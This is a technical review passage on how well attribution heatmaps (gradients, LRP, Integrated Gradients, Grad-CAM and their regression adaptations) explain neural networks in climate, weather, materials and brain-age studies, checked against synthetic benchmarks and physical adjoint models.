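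Mamalakis and colleagues accept that a sum may not represent more complex physical problems. Adding interactions would make the task more realistic, but the correct attributions would then be open to dispute. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for min($x_1$, $x_2$), so anyone who included this function in a benchmark would have to decide beforehand which is correct. The high score for occlusion is therefore weak evidence that it would work when inputs interact, as in a storm that needs both warm water and moist air.

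### Marking sensitivity as if it were contribution

The near-zero scores for the gradient and SmoothGrad are a poor measure of the quality of those maps. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each degree at some cell. The cell contributes 2 when it is a degree warmer than normal and −2 when it is a degree colder, but its sensitivity is 2 both times. Temperatures in the benchmark are below normal as often as above it, so even perfect sensitivities would have an average correlation of about zero with the contributions.

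A fair test would compare the gradient map with the slope of each $C_i$ at the cell's current value. The researchers also know this slope but don't report the comparison. They say gradient maps may be suitable for estimating sensitivity, so the low scores are a reason not to read the maps as contributions. Higgs and colleagues later used the equations of a simple chaotic system to build separate references for sensitivities and contributions, which lets them compare each kind of map with the quantity it is meant to estimate.

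### How the α1β0-rule loses the sign

The α1β0-rule of LRP passes back only positive contributions, so all its scores take the sign of the prediction. In the test map described above, it gave positive scores to the whole Atlantic, including cells that lowered the positive prediction, which one might have expected it to leave blank.

Mamalakis and colleagues checked how common this is by comparing the rule's maps with two altered versions of the true contributions. The first version set negative contributions to zero, and the second dropped the sign of every contribution. The maps consistently matched the second version better, so the rule marks influential cells regardless of whether they raised or lowered the output. Even so, the example map's correlation with the second version was only 0.58.

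A small network shows how a harmful pixel can get a positive score. Let

$$f = h_1 - 3h_2 + h_3,$$

where the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ both pass on the value of pixel $x_1$ and $h_3$ passes on $x_2$. For the image (1, 9), the output is 1 − 3 + 9 = 7, and the true contributions are −2 and 9. The α1β0-rule ignores the negative path through $h_2$ and divides the 7 between $h_1$ and $h_3$ in the ratio 1 to 9. Pixel $x_1$ gets 0.7 and $x_2$ gets 6.3. The map thus shows $x_1$ as a mild help, although it lowered the output by 2.

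The α1β0-rule can mix up the signs of contributions only when a pixel has at least two paths to the output, one positive and one negative. In a linear model each pixel has only one path, and the rule did not mix up the signs there. Deep networks have a huge number of paths, so the problem is likely to be common in them. Deep Taylor decomposition, a method that gives nearly the same maps as the α1β0-rule in ReLU networks, is also defined only for positive outputs, so it returned nothing for a test map with a negative output. A network that predicts departures from normal would give negative outputs about half the time.

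### Circles against squares

The synthetic ocean images did not show how the methods would behave on convolutional networks, so Mamalakis and colleagues designed a second benchmark with shapes in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. The network in this benchmark is a classifier, so applying the results to regression requires some caution.

Each image has 65 × 65 pixels and contains a random number of circular and square frames with random sizes and positions. Pixels on a frame are 1 and all others are 0. The network classifies each image by whether the circles or the squares cover more pixels. It has three convolution layers, each followed by max-pooling, and then three fully connected layers. After training on 450,000 images, it classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 test images correctly.

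The task is close to regression because the correct class is the sign of a number, the area of the squares minus the area of the circles. In one example, two squares cover 270 pixels and a circle covers 180, so the difference is 90. Measured from a blank image, each square pixel adds 1 to the difference and each circle pixel subtracts 1. The researchers used this as the true map and found the following correlations in their example images:

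| Method | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| LRP-comp | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| LRP-comp/flat | about 0.7 |
| Input×Gradient and LRP-z | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 |
| LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.1 to 0.2 |

LRP-comp uses the z-rule in the fully connected layers and the α1β0-rule in the convolution layers. LRP-comp/flat also divides the scores evenly among the pixels under each window in the lowest layers, which makes the map coarser. PatternAttribution uses the training data to estimate which part of the input carries information about the answer and which is a distraction. The reported ranking over many more images is similar.

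The α1β0-rule again lost the sign, giving positive scores to all frames, including those that counted against the chosen class. When the researchers instead asked why the network had rejected the other class, all frames received negative scores.

LRP-comp may lead partly because of how the benchmark's true map is designed. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, object that the benchmark checks only whether a pixel's effect is positive or negative, not how large it is. The true map gives every pixel of a frame the same strength, so methods that spread their scores smoothly over the frame do better. If the network recognises squares mainly by their corners, a faithful map would be brightest there and would score lower on the benchmark.

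A pixel also counts as part of a circle only because of the pixels around it. Removing half a circle could leave an arc that the network no longer treats as a circle, so the effect of the removal need not equal the number of pixels removed. The equal scores are a sensible convention, but less well justified than the contributions in the ocean benchmark, where each cell has its own function. Tests on brain scans with a known signal region also produce a different ranking.

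Oddly, SmoothGrad's gradients were mostly negative in the first example image and mostly positive in the second. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which is 5 to 10 times the level that Smilkov and colleagues preferred for photographs. The frames are barely visible in the noisy copies, so this result may reflect the noise level more than the method.

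### Noisy maps of atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis and colleagues then applied the same methods to their network that classifies simulated weather maps as having no atmospheric rivers, one, or at least two. Each input has 192 × 192 pixels and three channels, two for wind and one for water vapour. Because only 456 labelled days were available, the researchers cut each world map into six pieces and trained the network on 2,370 of the pieces. It classified 62% of the test pieces correctly.

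For a piece with two rivers, the maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z were too noisy to interpret. LRP-comp and DeepSHAP marked the winds around the rivers more clearly. The researchers attribute the noise to gradient shattering, a loss of smoothness, because this network is almost twice as deep as the one for shapes.

Depth is a plausible cause, but the network for shapes also had about 190 times as many training images and was right 99% of the time. A network that has learned its task poorly may respond erratically to its input, in which case a noisy map could be faithful. Training networks of different depths on the same data would separate these explanations.

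The researchers concluded from the clearer maps that the network had used the winds associated with the rivers. Their evidence is that the maps line up with the experts' outlines, which makes the maps plausible. The shape benchmark adds some support for LRP-comp, but much less for DeepSHAP, which did no better there than Integrated Gradients. The researchers recommend looking at many methods together, but this helps only if the methods can fail independently. Input×Gradient and LRP-z can't do so in a ReLU network, because they always produce the same map.

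### Shifting every pixel by −1

The shape benchmark also shows what happens when the data change but the prediction doesn't. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the frames became 0 and the background became −1. They then changed the biases in the first layer to compensate. If every input to neuron $j$ falls by 1, its weighted sum falls by the sum of its weights, so the new bias is

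$$b_j^* = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}.$$

Every neuron then has the same value as before, and so does the output. (If the network pads its images with zeros, the padding has to become −1 as well.)

For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU($2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$), where $x_1$ is a frame pixel and $x_2$ is a background pixel. With the original pixel values, 1 and 0, its output is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. After the shift, the pixel values are 0 and −1 and the bias is 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5, so the output is still 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. But the Input×Gradient scores change from (2, 0) to (0, 1), which moves the attribution from the frame to the background.

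The same thing happened in the full network. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, LRP-z, LRP-α1β0 and LRP-comp (the best method before the shift) stopped scoring the frames themselves, and most highlighted only the frames' edges. Training a new network on the shifted images gave very similar maps, so adjusting the biases did not cause the change.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps stayed similar because subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope. LRP-comp/flat was unaffected because its lowest layer doesn't use the pixel values. PatternAttribution and DeepSHAP use the range of values in the training data, which shifts along with the image. Stability under a shift is useful, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same map for every image would also be stable.

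Mamalakis and colleagues call the underlying problem "ignorance of zero input", meaning that a method gives a pixel a score of zero just because the pixel's value is zero. Their simplest example is a sum of cosines with every input at zero. Each term contributes cos(0) = 1, but Input×Gradient scores every input as zero. These contributions are relative to an output of zero, as in the earlier example with a sine and a cosine.

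The failure of Integrated Gradients comes from the choice of reference, not the method. An all-zero image represented a blank image before the shift, but afterwards it represented one in which every pixel had the value of a frame. The true map for the shifted images uses −1 as the reference, so the test compared maps calculated from different references. With −1 as its reference, Integrated Gradients would follow the same path as before and return the original map. Input×Gradient can't be corrected this way because it has no adjustable reference.

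### From kelvin to Celsius

A change of units can have the same effect, as the researchers point out. Converting a temperature map from kelvin to Celsius subtracts 273.15 from every pixel, and a network with adjusted biases would make identical forecasts from either map. Suppose that its predicted rainfall rises by 0.01 mm per degree at two patches of sea, one at 0 °C and one at 27 °C. Input×Gradient gives these scores:

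| Units of the input | Patch at 0 °C | Patch at 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 0 mm | 0.27 mm |
| Kelvin | 2.73 mm | 3.00 mm |

Only the warm patch appears to matter when temperatures are in Celsius, but the two patches look almost equal in kelvin. Since all sea temperatures are fairly close to 290 K, the kelvin map is nearly a sensitivity map multiplied by a constant. Both maps are correct, but the Celsius map measures contributions relative to the freezing point of water and the kelvin map relative to absolute zero. Few climate scientists would choose either as a reference.

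Standardising the data, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread, makes the choice between kelvin and Celsius irrelevant, but Input×Gradient then gives a score of zero to any pixel at the mean. For the atmospheric rivers, the researchers used one mean per channel, so a pixel scores zero whenever its wind equals the average over all places and days, even if that wind is unusual for its location.

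### Newer benchmarks

Later tests with known answers produced different rankings. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared 13 methods on images of simple shapes over textured backgrounds. They measured how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the true map, so a distance of 0 is a perfect match. With a varied set of backgrounds, the distances were 0.022 for LRP, 0.030 for both Integrated Gradients and the gradient, and 0.249 for SmoothGrad. LIME, which covers parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, had a distance of 0.394.

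The gradient did as well as Integrated Gradients here, although it scored near zero on the artificial oceans. One likely reason is that the measure treats each map as a probability distribution, which has no negative values, so methods aren't penalized for getting signs wrong. Methods that cover parts of the image did badly here, although one of them, occlusion, was among the best on the oceans. The researchers think covering parts of these images produced inputs unlike the training data. In the oceans, setting a cell to zero just returns it to its normal temperature.

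The closest match to a convolutional regressor is a set of images described by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*. Each image has 128 × 128 pixels and contains up to two circles, two squares and two crosses. A small convolutional network learns to predict

$$y = 0.55\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}g_1\big) + 0.27\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}g_2\big) + 0.18\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}g_3\big),$$

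where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the counts of the three shapes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The output is continuous, but the true map is questionable because the researchers treat the weights 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 as the correct importance of the shapes. If two circles correspond to $g_1 = 1$, a single circle contributes 0.55 × sin(π/4) = 0.39, not 0.55. The weights are therefore the right contributions only when a shape appears the maximum number of times. The function is also another sum without interactions between the kinds of shape. The researchers checked their true maps against LIME, which is circular because such a benchmark is meant to test whether methods like LIME can be trusted.

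More recent work focuses on the gap between the network and the function it is trained to approximate. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known contributions are trustworthy only when paired with handcrafted models, because a trained network may have learned a different function. Setting the weights by hand removes this gap, but a handcrafted network may lack the noisy gradients and redundant paths that make trained networks hard to explain. An attribution method could therefore pass this test and still fail on trained networks.

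Another approach derives the ground truth from the trained network itself. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on a set of artificial bird pictures whose parts, such as wings and beaks, can be removed cleanly. The true importance of a part is the change in the network's output when that part is removed. They extend this to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and find significant limitations in nine widely used methods. Their definition is a form of occlusion, so it shares occlusion's weakness with joint effects.

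The models in that framework are classifiers. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also uses a classifier, with images of coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. However, the subtraction does not require a classifier. A researcher could paste artificial storms onto a calm simulated ocean, train a convolutional network to predict total rainfall, and remove the storms one at a time and in pairs. The output would change by some number of millimetres each time, and comparing the single and paired removals would show how much the storms' effects depend on each other.

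## Weather models compared with physical equations

Physical equations describe how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, so weather forecasters can check a heatmap without inventing a function to test it on. Long before neural networks, meteorologists used these equations to compute how a forecast responds to small changes in its starting conditions. A gradient map shows the same kind of quantity, so forecasters can check one against the other.

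### Adjoint sensitivity

A forecast model $M$ turns a starting state $x_0$ into a later state $x_t = M(x_0)$. A small change $\delta x_0$ at the start changes the forecast by approximately

$$\delta x_t = \mathbf{M}\,\delta x_0,$$

where $\mathbf{M}$ is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Chrust, in *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, calls this the tangent linear model and puts its cost at about 1.5 times that of the forecast itself. One run shows what a single change does everywhere. The adjoint model works in the opposite direction. It starts from one number $J$ computed from the forecast, such as the average wind over a bay, and uses the transposed table:

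$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = \mathbf{M}^{T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_t}.$$

A single backward run gives the sensitivity of $J$ to every value in the starting state.

The Lorenz system is small enough to show the steps. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy-\tfrac83 z.$$

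With the simplest stepping scheme and a step of 0.01, the new $x$ is $0.9x + 0.1y$, so its derivatives are (0.9, 0.1, 0). At the state (1, 2, 20), the derivatives of the new $y$ are (0.08, 0.99, −0.01). The sensitivity of $x$ after two steps is therefore

$$0.9\,(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 0.1\,(0.08,\ 0.99,\ -0.01) = (0.818,\ 0.189,\ -0.001).$$

The variable $z$ has no effect on $x$ in one step, but after two steps it has a slight effect through $y$.

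Computing a network's gradient is the same procedure as running a physical model's adjoint, with layers in place of time steps. The two methods are equivalent, according to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025). *What Is an Adjoint Model?*, a standard introduction, describes sensitivity analysis as the main use of adjoint models. Any trained network comes with its gradient, but programmers have to write and maintain a physical model's adjoint separately. The physical adjoint also has a short range because it relies on a linear approximation. The Glossary of Meteorology's *Tangent linear approximation* entry states that this approximation generally holds for two to three days in dry models of large weather systems.

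### Three references for the Lorenz system

Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system 0.25 time units ahead, or 25 steps. It is fully connected, with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons, and its R² on test data was 0.9999. They then took three explanation formulas and replaced the network's derivatives with those of the equations:

| Reference computed from the equations | Methods that fall into its group |
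|---|---|
| Derivative alone | Gradient map |
| Derivative times the state | Input×Gradient, three LRP rules |
| Derivative averaged along a path, times the change from the mean state | Integrated Gradients, exact Shapley values |

The researchers compared the strengths of the scores over 500 states. Leaving out the α1β0-rule of LRP, each method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with its own reference, but the correlation with the wrong reference was only 0.19 to 0.33. The signs of the scores distinguished the references less clearly. Methods got 90% to 100% of the signs right against the matching reference and 65% to 76% against another, where guessing would get about half.

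The gradient map scored near zero when compared with contributions on the artificial oceans, but it does well here because it is compared with its own reference. The Lorenz equations also contain products of variables, so the inputs interact, unlike in that additive benchmark.

For Integrated Gradients, the comparison tests whether the network's derivatives resemble those of the equations along the integration path. The high scores do not show that the method divides credit correctly, because the reference uses the same formula and any unfairness in it cancels out. The match is slightly more informative for Shapley values, which come from a different formula.

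The α1β0-rule did worst of the three LRP rules. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with Input×Gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two. The network is nearly perfect and the other methods recover its behaviour, so the problem is in the rule.

### Where good forecasts hide poor sensitivities

The state of the Lorenz system traces a shape like a butterfly's wings, circling in one wing for a while and then crossing to the other. Neighbouring states stay close together within a wing, so forecasting is easy there, but in the corridor between the wings a tiny difference determines which wing the state enters next.

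Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations tended to be better where the forecasts were worse. They measured how unevenly the equations stretch small changes in different directions. The stretching is most uneven in the corridor. As it became more uneven, disagreement with the matching reference fell for six of the seven methods, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80, while forecast error rose slightly, with a correlation of 0.23.

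They think this happens because errors barely grow within a wing, so a network can have many different wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. In the corridor, a network that misjudged the dominant direction would soon send states to the wrong wing, so training penalises wrong sensitivities most heavily there.

The measure of disagreement, the angle between the two sets of scores, probably adds to the effect because it depends on relative errors. If the true sensitivities in the corridor are (10, 1) and the network's are (10.1, 0.9), the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9999. If the true values within a wing are (0.2, 0.2) and the network's are (0.3, 0.1), the cosine is only 0.89, although each value is off by 0.1 in both cases. Some of the poor agreement within the wings may therefore concern effects too small to matter to a forecaster. These errors still matter to a scientist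 reading the map, who would wrongly conclude that one input has three times the influence of the other.

### Cyclone Xynthia

Full weather models have millions of inputs, and their physical adjoints approximate the real atmosphere. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compares a network with such an adjoint for Xynthia, a storm that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. The network, a Spherical Fourier Neural Operator, represents each global field as a sum of wave patterns and learns how to adjust them. It forecasts 73 variables on a 0.25° grid in six-hour steps.

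The researchers ran the network for six steps and computed the gradient of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. They compared the results with maps from an earlier study that used the adjoint of COAMPS, a physics-based regional model. Both methods highlighted the same filament of moisture, about 40 km wide, west of the Azores and inside an atmospheric river. More moisture in the filament, or less on either side of it, would have strengthened the storm. The network also reproduced an S-shaped band of sensitivity to the north–south wind. When the researchers lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitivities to geopotential (roughly, the height of a pressure level) moved west, as they should where weather travels east.

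This is encouraging, but the researchers call the comparison "purely qualitative". The models start from different data, and some variables have only approximate counterparts, such as relative humidity in one and specific humidity in the other. The network's strongest sensitivities were generally weaker than the adjoint's, and its patterns were coarser. The network was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers know of no physical reason for this. It depended heavily on geopotential, both in this case and in two typhoons.

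Xynthia was in the training data, which would be a serious flaw in a test of forecasting. It matters less here because the network was never given the correct sensitivities during training, so it could not have memorised them.

Baño-Medina and colleagues also checked the map against the network by changing the starting state along the sensitivity pattern, by amounts similar to ordinary measurement error. The kinetic energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in places, and fell by about as much when they reversed the change. Applying the same pattern 20° further west had almost no effect. The map therefore describes the network's behaviour well. The comparison with COAMPS tests whether that behaviour is physical. In that comparison, the network's surface pressure responded less than the physical model's.

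### GraphCast and the jet stream

*Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) reports a much less favorable result for GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast is a graph neural network, in which each point updates its values using those of the points linked to it. The researchers chose a point in the core of a jet stream and computed how the temperature there depended on conditions six hours earlier. They compared the result with the adjoint of MPAS-A, a conventional weather model.

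| Sensitivity to | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Wave pattern upstream | Only at the chosen point |
| Eastward wind | Smooth pattern upstream | Similar but noisier pattern, plus a strong spot at the chosen point |
| Humidity | Pattern upstream | Pattern about ten times as strong, plus a spot at the chosen point |

The spot is hard to justify because air in a 50 m/s jet travels about 1,080 km in six hours, so the temperature at the chosen point should depend mainly on conditions far upstream. One possible cause of the spot in the temperature map is that GraphCast predicts the change in each value and adds it to the current one. The current temperature then passes straight to the output with a sensitivity of 1, unless the rest of the network learns to cancel it. The researchers don't test this explanation, and it would not account for the spots for wind and humidity.

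A programming error is an unlikely explanation. Tian and colleagues compared the derivatives with the effects of small changes to the input. They also ran the derivatives forwards and backwards, and the two results agreed to 15 digits. The gradient map accurately shows how GraphCast responds.

The humidity result is weaker evidence against GraphCast. The MPAS-A adjoint leaves out processes smaller than the grid, including convection, through which moisture has much of its effect on temperature. GraphCast learned from data that include those processes, so part of the tenfold difference could come from this omission. The researchers chose cases to limit this problem, but nobody can tell from the comparison how much of it remains.

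They also tested NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses neural networks for the small-scale processes. Its upstream sensitivities were reasonable, but there was noise at various heights, which they attribute to the neural networks.

Other results for GraphCast are more favourable. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026) reports correlations of at least 0.7 between machine-learning and physical adjoints in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. Its example compares GraphCast with COAMPS for heavy rain in California.

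The two findings are compatible, because a correlation is the same even if one map is ten times too strong. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half the variance unexplained, so a map can still contain a spurious spot. The tasks differ too, since Tian and colleagues looked at one point after one six-hour step. Neither result supports a general conclusion about GraphCast.

### Four networks and one matched adjoint

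In these comparisons, the network and the physical model differ in data, resolution and variables as well as in what they have learned. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed most of those differences in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They simulated a fluid heated from below on a 128 × 64 grid, trained four networks on the same 50 simulations, and computed the reference with the simulator's own adjoint. The quantity to explain was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead.

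| Network | Main operation | Forecast rank | Cosine similarity to the adjoint | Relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | Attention along each axis | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | Attention within shifting windows | 2 | 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | Wave patterns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | Wave patterns | 4 | 0.3 | about 2 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. But the second-best forecaster's sensitivities were no more accurate than those of the worst. In the last column, three of the four networks have relative errors above 1, so their sensitivities are less accurate than a map of zeros, which would have a relative error of 1.

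A network can predict values accurately and still get the slopes wrong, because training rewards correct values and constrains slopes only indirectly. For example, if a network learned $f(x) + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ instead of $f(x)$, its output would never be off by more than 0.01, but its slope could be off by as much as 10.

Slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather centre, attribute the problem to the usual training target, squared error. A network that minimises it learns the average outcome, so its gradients suppress the growing disturbances that make weather chaotic. This may well happen when the starting data omit details that affect the outcome, but it can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues trained all four networks with the same measure of error and got very different sensitivities. The Lorenz network also minimised squared error, and its sensitivities were best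 in the chaotic corridor, where the starting state contained everything needed to determine the outcome.

### A wrong map or the wrong physics

When a heatmap disagrees with the physics, either the map or the network may be wrong. Changing the input and running the network again can show which. If a gradient map gives a sensitivity of 0.5 mm of rain per degree at some cell, warming that cell by 0.1 °C should add about 0.05 mm to the prediction. If the prediction changes by about that amount, the map describes the network correctly, and the disagreement comes from the network or the physical reference. Otherwise, the map is wrong or the change was too large for a linear estimate.

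Chen and colleagues did this with a set of changes. Each network's gradients closely predicted its own responses, but those responses differed from the simulator's. The networks' poor sensitivities, like GraphCast's spot, are therefore correct maps of models that learned the wrong physics. The α1β0 map of the Lorenz network, by contrast, represents a good model poorly.

A researcher can replace a bad map with one from another method, but a better method won't repair a faulty network and could even hide the fault. For example, applying SmoothGrad to GraphCast might fade the spot and make the map look more like the physical adjoint without changing how GraphCast responds.

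A model's gradients can be useful without being physically correct. Higgs and colleagues describe a study that used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state, which cut its ten-day forecast errors by 86%. They see this as a way to expose errors in the starting data, but the adjustments could also be compensating for errors in GraphCast. A fair test would be to run an unrelated model from the adjusted state. Doyle and Lloveras consider GraphCast's sensitivities valid to ten days or more, but physical adjoints can't confirm this because they are only valid for much shorter forecasts.

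### What carries over to convolutional networks

None of the networks compared with an adjoint here is an ordinary convolutional regressor. The equivalence between gradients and adjoint sensitivities applies to convolutional regressors too, because it holds for any differentiable network. The warning about forecast skill also applies, since they are trained on output errors. The particular faults may not appear in them, because GraphCast's spot and the Swin Transformer's fragmented patches could depend on how those networks are built. Chen and colleagues stress that their architectural explanations are still hypotheses.

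A convolutional network's output also has exactly zero sensitivity to inputs outside its receptive field. Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn's radar network has a receptive field of 48 × 48 pixels, which on a 0.25° grid would reach about 670 km north or south of its centre. However well it was trained, a network with that reach could not show the influence of air arriving from 1,080 km to the north or south.

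The closest case is CTEFNet, which Chen and colleagues examined without an adjoint. It passes 12 months of ocean and atmosphere maps through convolution layers and then a Transformer, and predicts an index of El Niño for the next 24 months. Its gradients, averaged over 11 El Niño events, show that a warmer eastern Pacific and a cooler tropical North Atlantic about nine months earlier both raise the predicted index. The patterns remained when individual strong events were removed, and the gradients correctly predicted how the network responded to larger changes in the input.

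Those checks establish that the maps are stable and describe the network. The evidence that the network has learned real physics is that the patterns match accepted accounts of how El Niño develops. Chen and colleagues describe this as consistency, not direct validation. Their maps show only cells that passed a 5% significance test. About one in twenty cells with no true average sensitivity would pass by chance, and because neighbouring cells are correlated, these cells could form patches that look like physical features.

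## Silica glass and activation maps adapted to regression

A simulated sheet of glass allows a more direct check of a heatmap than an adjoint does, because the simulation records which bond breaks first. In *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022) trained a convolutional network to predict how far a sheet stretches before its first bond breaks, and compared the network's heatmaps with the place where the sheet broke. They used a version of Grad-CAM, which scores the cells of a layer inside the network instead of the pixels. Grad-CAM was designed for classifiers, and different adaptations to regression can give very different maps.

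### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolution layer, usually the last one. A backward pass gives the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to every value in these maps. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ positions of a feature map gives that map a single weight, $\alpha_k$. The heatmap $L$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

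$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Interpolation then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Suppose a network predicts the strain at which a sheet breaks, and its last convolution layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps. The first responds to patches that strengthen the sheet and the second to weak spots:

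$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-5\\-3&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradients are 2 and −3, so the weighted sum and the final map are

$$2A^1-3A^2=\begin{pmatrix}8&-1\\-9&2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

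The largest score belonged to the weak spot at the bottom left, and it has vanished from the map.

For some networks, the weighted sum accounts exactly for the prediction as long as negative values are kept. If a network averages each feature map over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of the averages, the scores of the cells add up to the prediction minus the output bias, so each score is a contribution in the units of the output. The standard form of ResNet50, which Font-Clos and colleagues adapted, ends in this way, so a signed map of its last layer would divide the predicted strain among the cells.

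### Negative evidence for a class and for a quantity

Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to keep only the evidence for one class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, features of the dog tend to lower the score for "cat", so without this step the cat's map may also mark the dog. They tested this on photographs by drawing a box around the brightest area and comparing it with the object's true position. The error rate was 59.65% with the negative values removed and 74.98% with them left in.

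The original Grad-CAM shows only the evidence that raises a score. In a classifier, the user can recover some of what it leaves out by making a map for another class. For example, a dog missing from the map for "cat" can appear in the map for "dog". A regressor has only one output, and the evidence that lowers it matters as much as the evidence that raises it. If a sheet breaks early because of one bad defect, the original Grad-CAM may highlight the rest of the sheet and leave out the defect.

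The benefit of ReLU is disputed even for classifiers. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) reports the best results without ReLU, and *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proposes an extra network branch to restore signed scores.

### How researchers changed the method

Font-Clos and colleagues replace the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps weak spots in the heatmap but makes them look the same as strong patches.

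Govi, Sapienza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, also take the absolute value, for a network that estimates the orientation of objects in photographs. In addition, they replace the average gradient with the square root of the sum of squared gradients, so that opposite gradients can't cancel. Cancelling is a serious risk when the output is a position. If a network predicts the horizontal coordinate of a crack from a feature map that marks defects, a defect on the left lowers the coordinate and one on the right raises it. The average gradient can then be close to zero even though the feature locates the crack. But squaring also removes the sign of each weight, so two features with opposite effects add up when they should offset each other.

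Another option, from Selvaraju and colleagues, is to reverse the sign of the gradients before applying the ReLU, so the map shows only what lowers the output. The ordinary and reversed maps together contain the full signed sum.

LayerCAM, a later method, gives every position its own weight instead of one weight per feature map, and keeps only positive gradients. The table applies each version to the two feature maps above:

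| Version | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 8 | −1 | −9 | 2 |
| Original Grad-CAM | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed gradients | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Squared gradients | 17.0 | 10.9 | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| LayerCAM, one layer | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Of these maps, only the signed sum shows both the size and the direction of each cell's effect. For a physical quantity such as strain, there seems to be no good reason to prefer the others.

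### Two maps of brain age

Feng, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning*, made activation maps for a network that estimates age from brain scans with an average error of 4.06 years. They describe their adaptation as "highlighting the small-valued gradient" but give no formula. If the phrase means replacing each gradient with the inverse of its size, the weights in the example become 0.58 for the first feature map and 0.47 for the second. The feature with less influence on the output then gets more weight, nearly the opposite of what most readers would expect from a heatmap.

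The researchers conclude that the frontal lobe is prominent at all adult ages. Their other evidence comes from separate networks trained on single lobes, which had errors of 5.33 years for the frontal lobe, 5.81 for the temporal lobe and 7.66 for the occipital lobe. These errors indicate how much information about age each lobe contains, but not which lobe the whole-brain network relies on, because several regions carry overlapping information and that network could rely on any of them.

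Sun, Dalton and colleagues (2025), in *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity*, adapted LayerCAM to three dimensions. The network's input is a map of how closely activity in each part of the brain follows activity in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. For 708 people aged 36 to 90, its average error in predicting age was 7.30 years. They made a map from each of the five convolution layers, added the maps, and divided the sum by its maximum. Because of this division, the scores are no longer in years, and a person whose map is weak throughout counts as much in the group average as anyone else.

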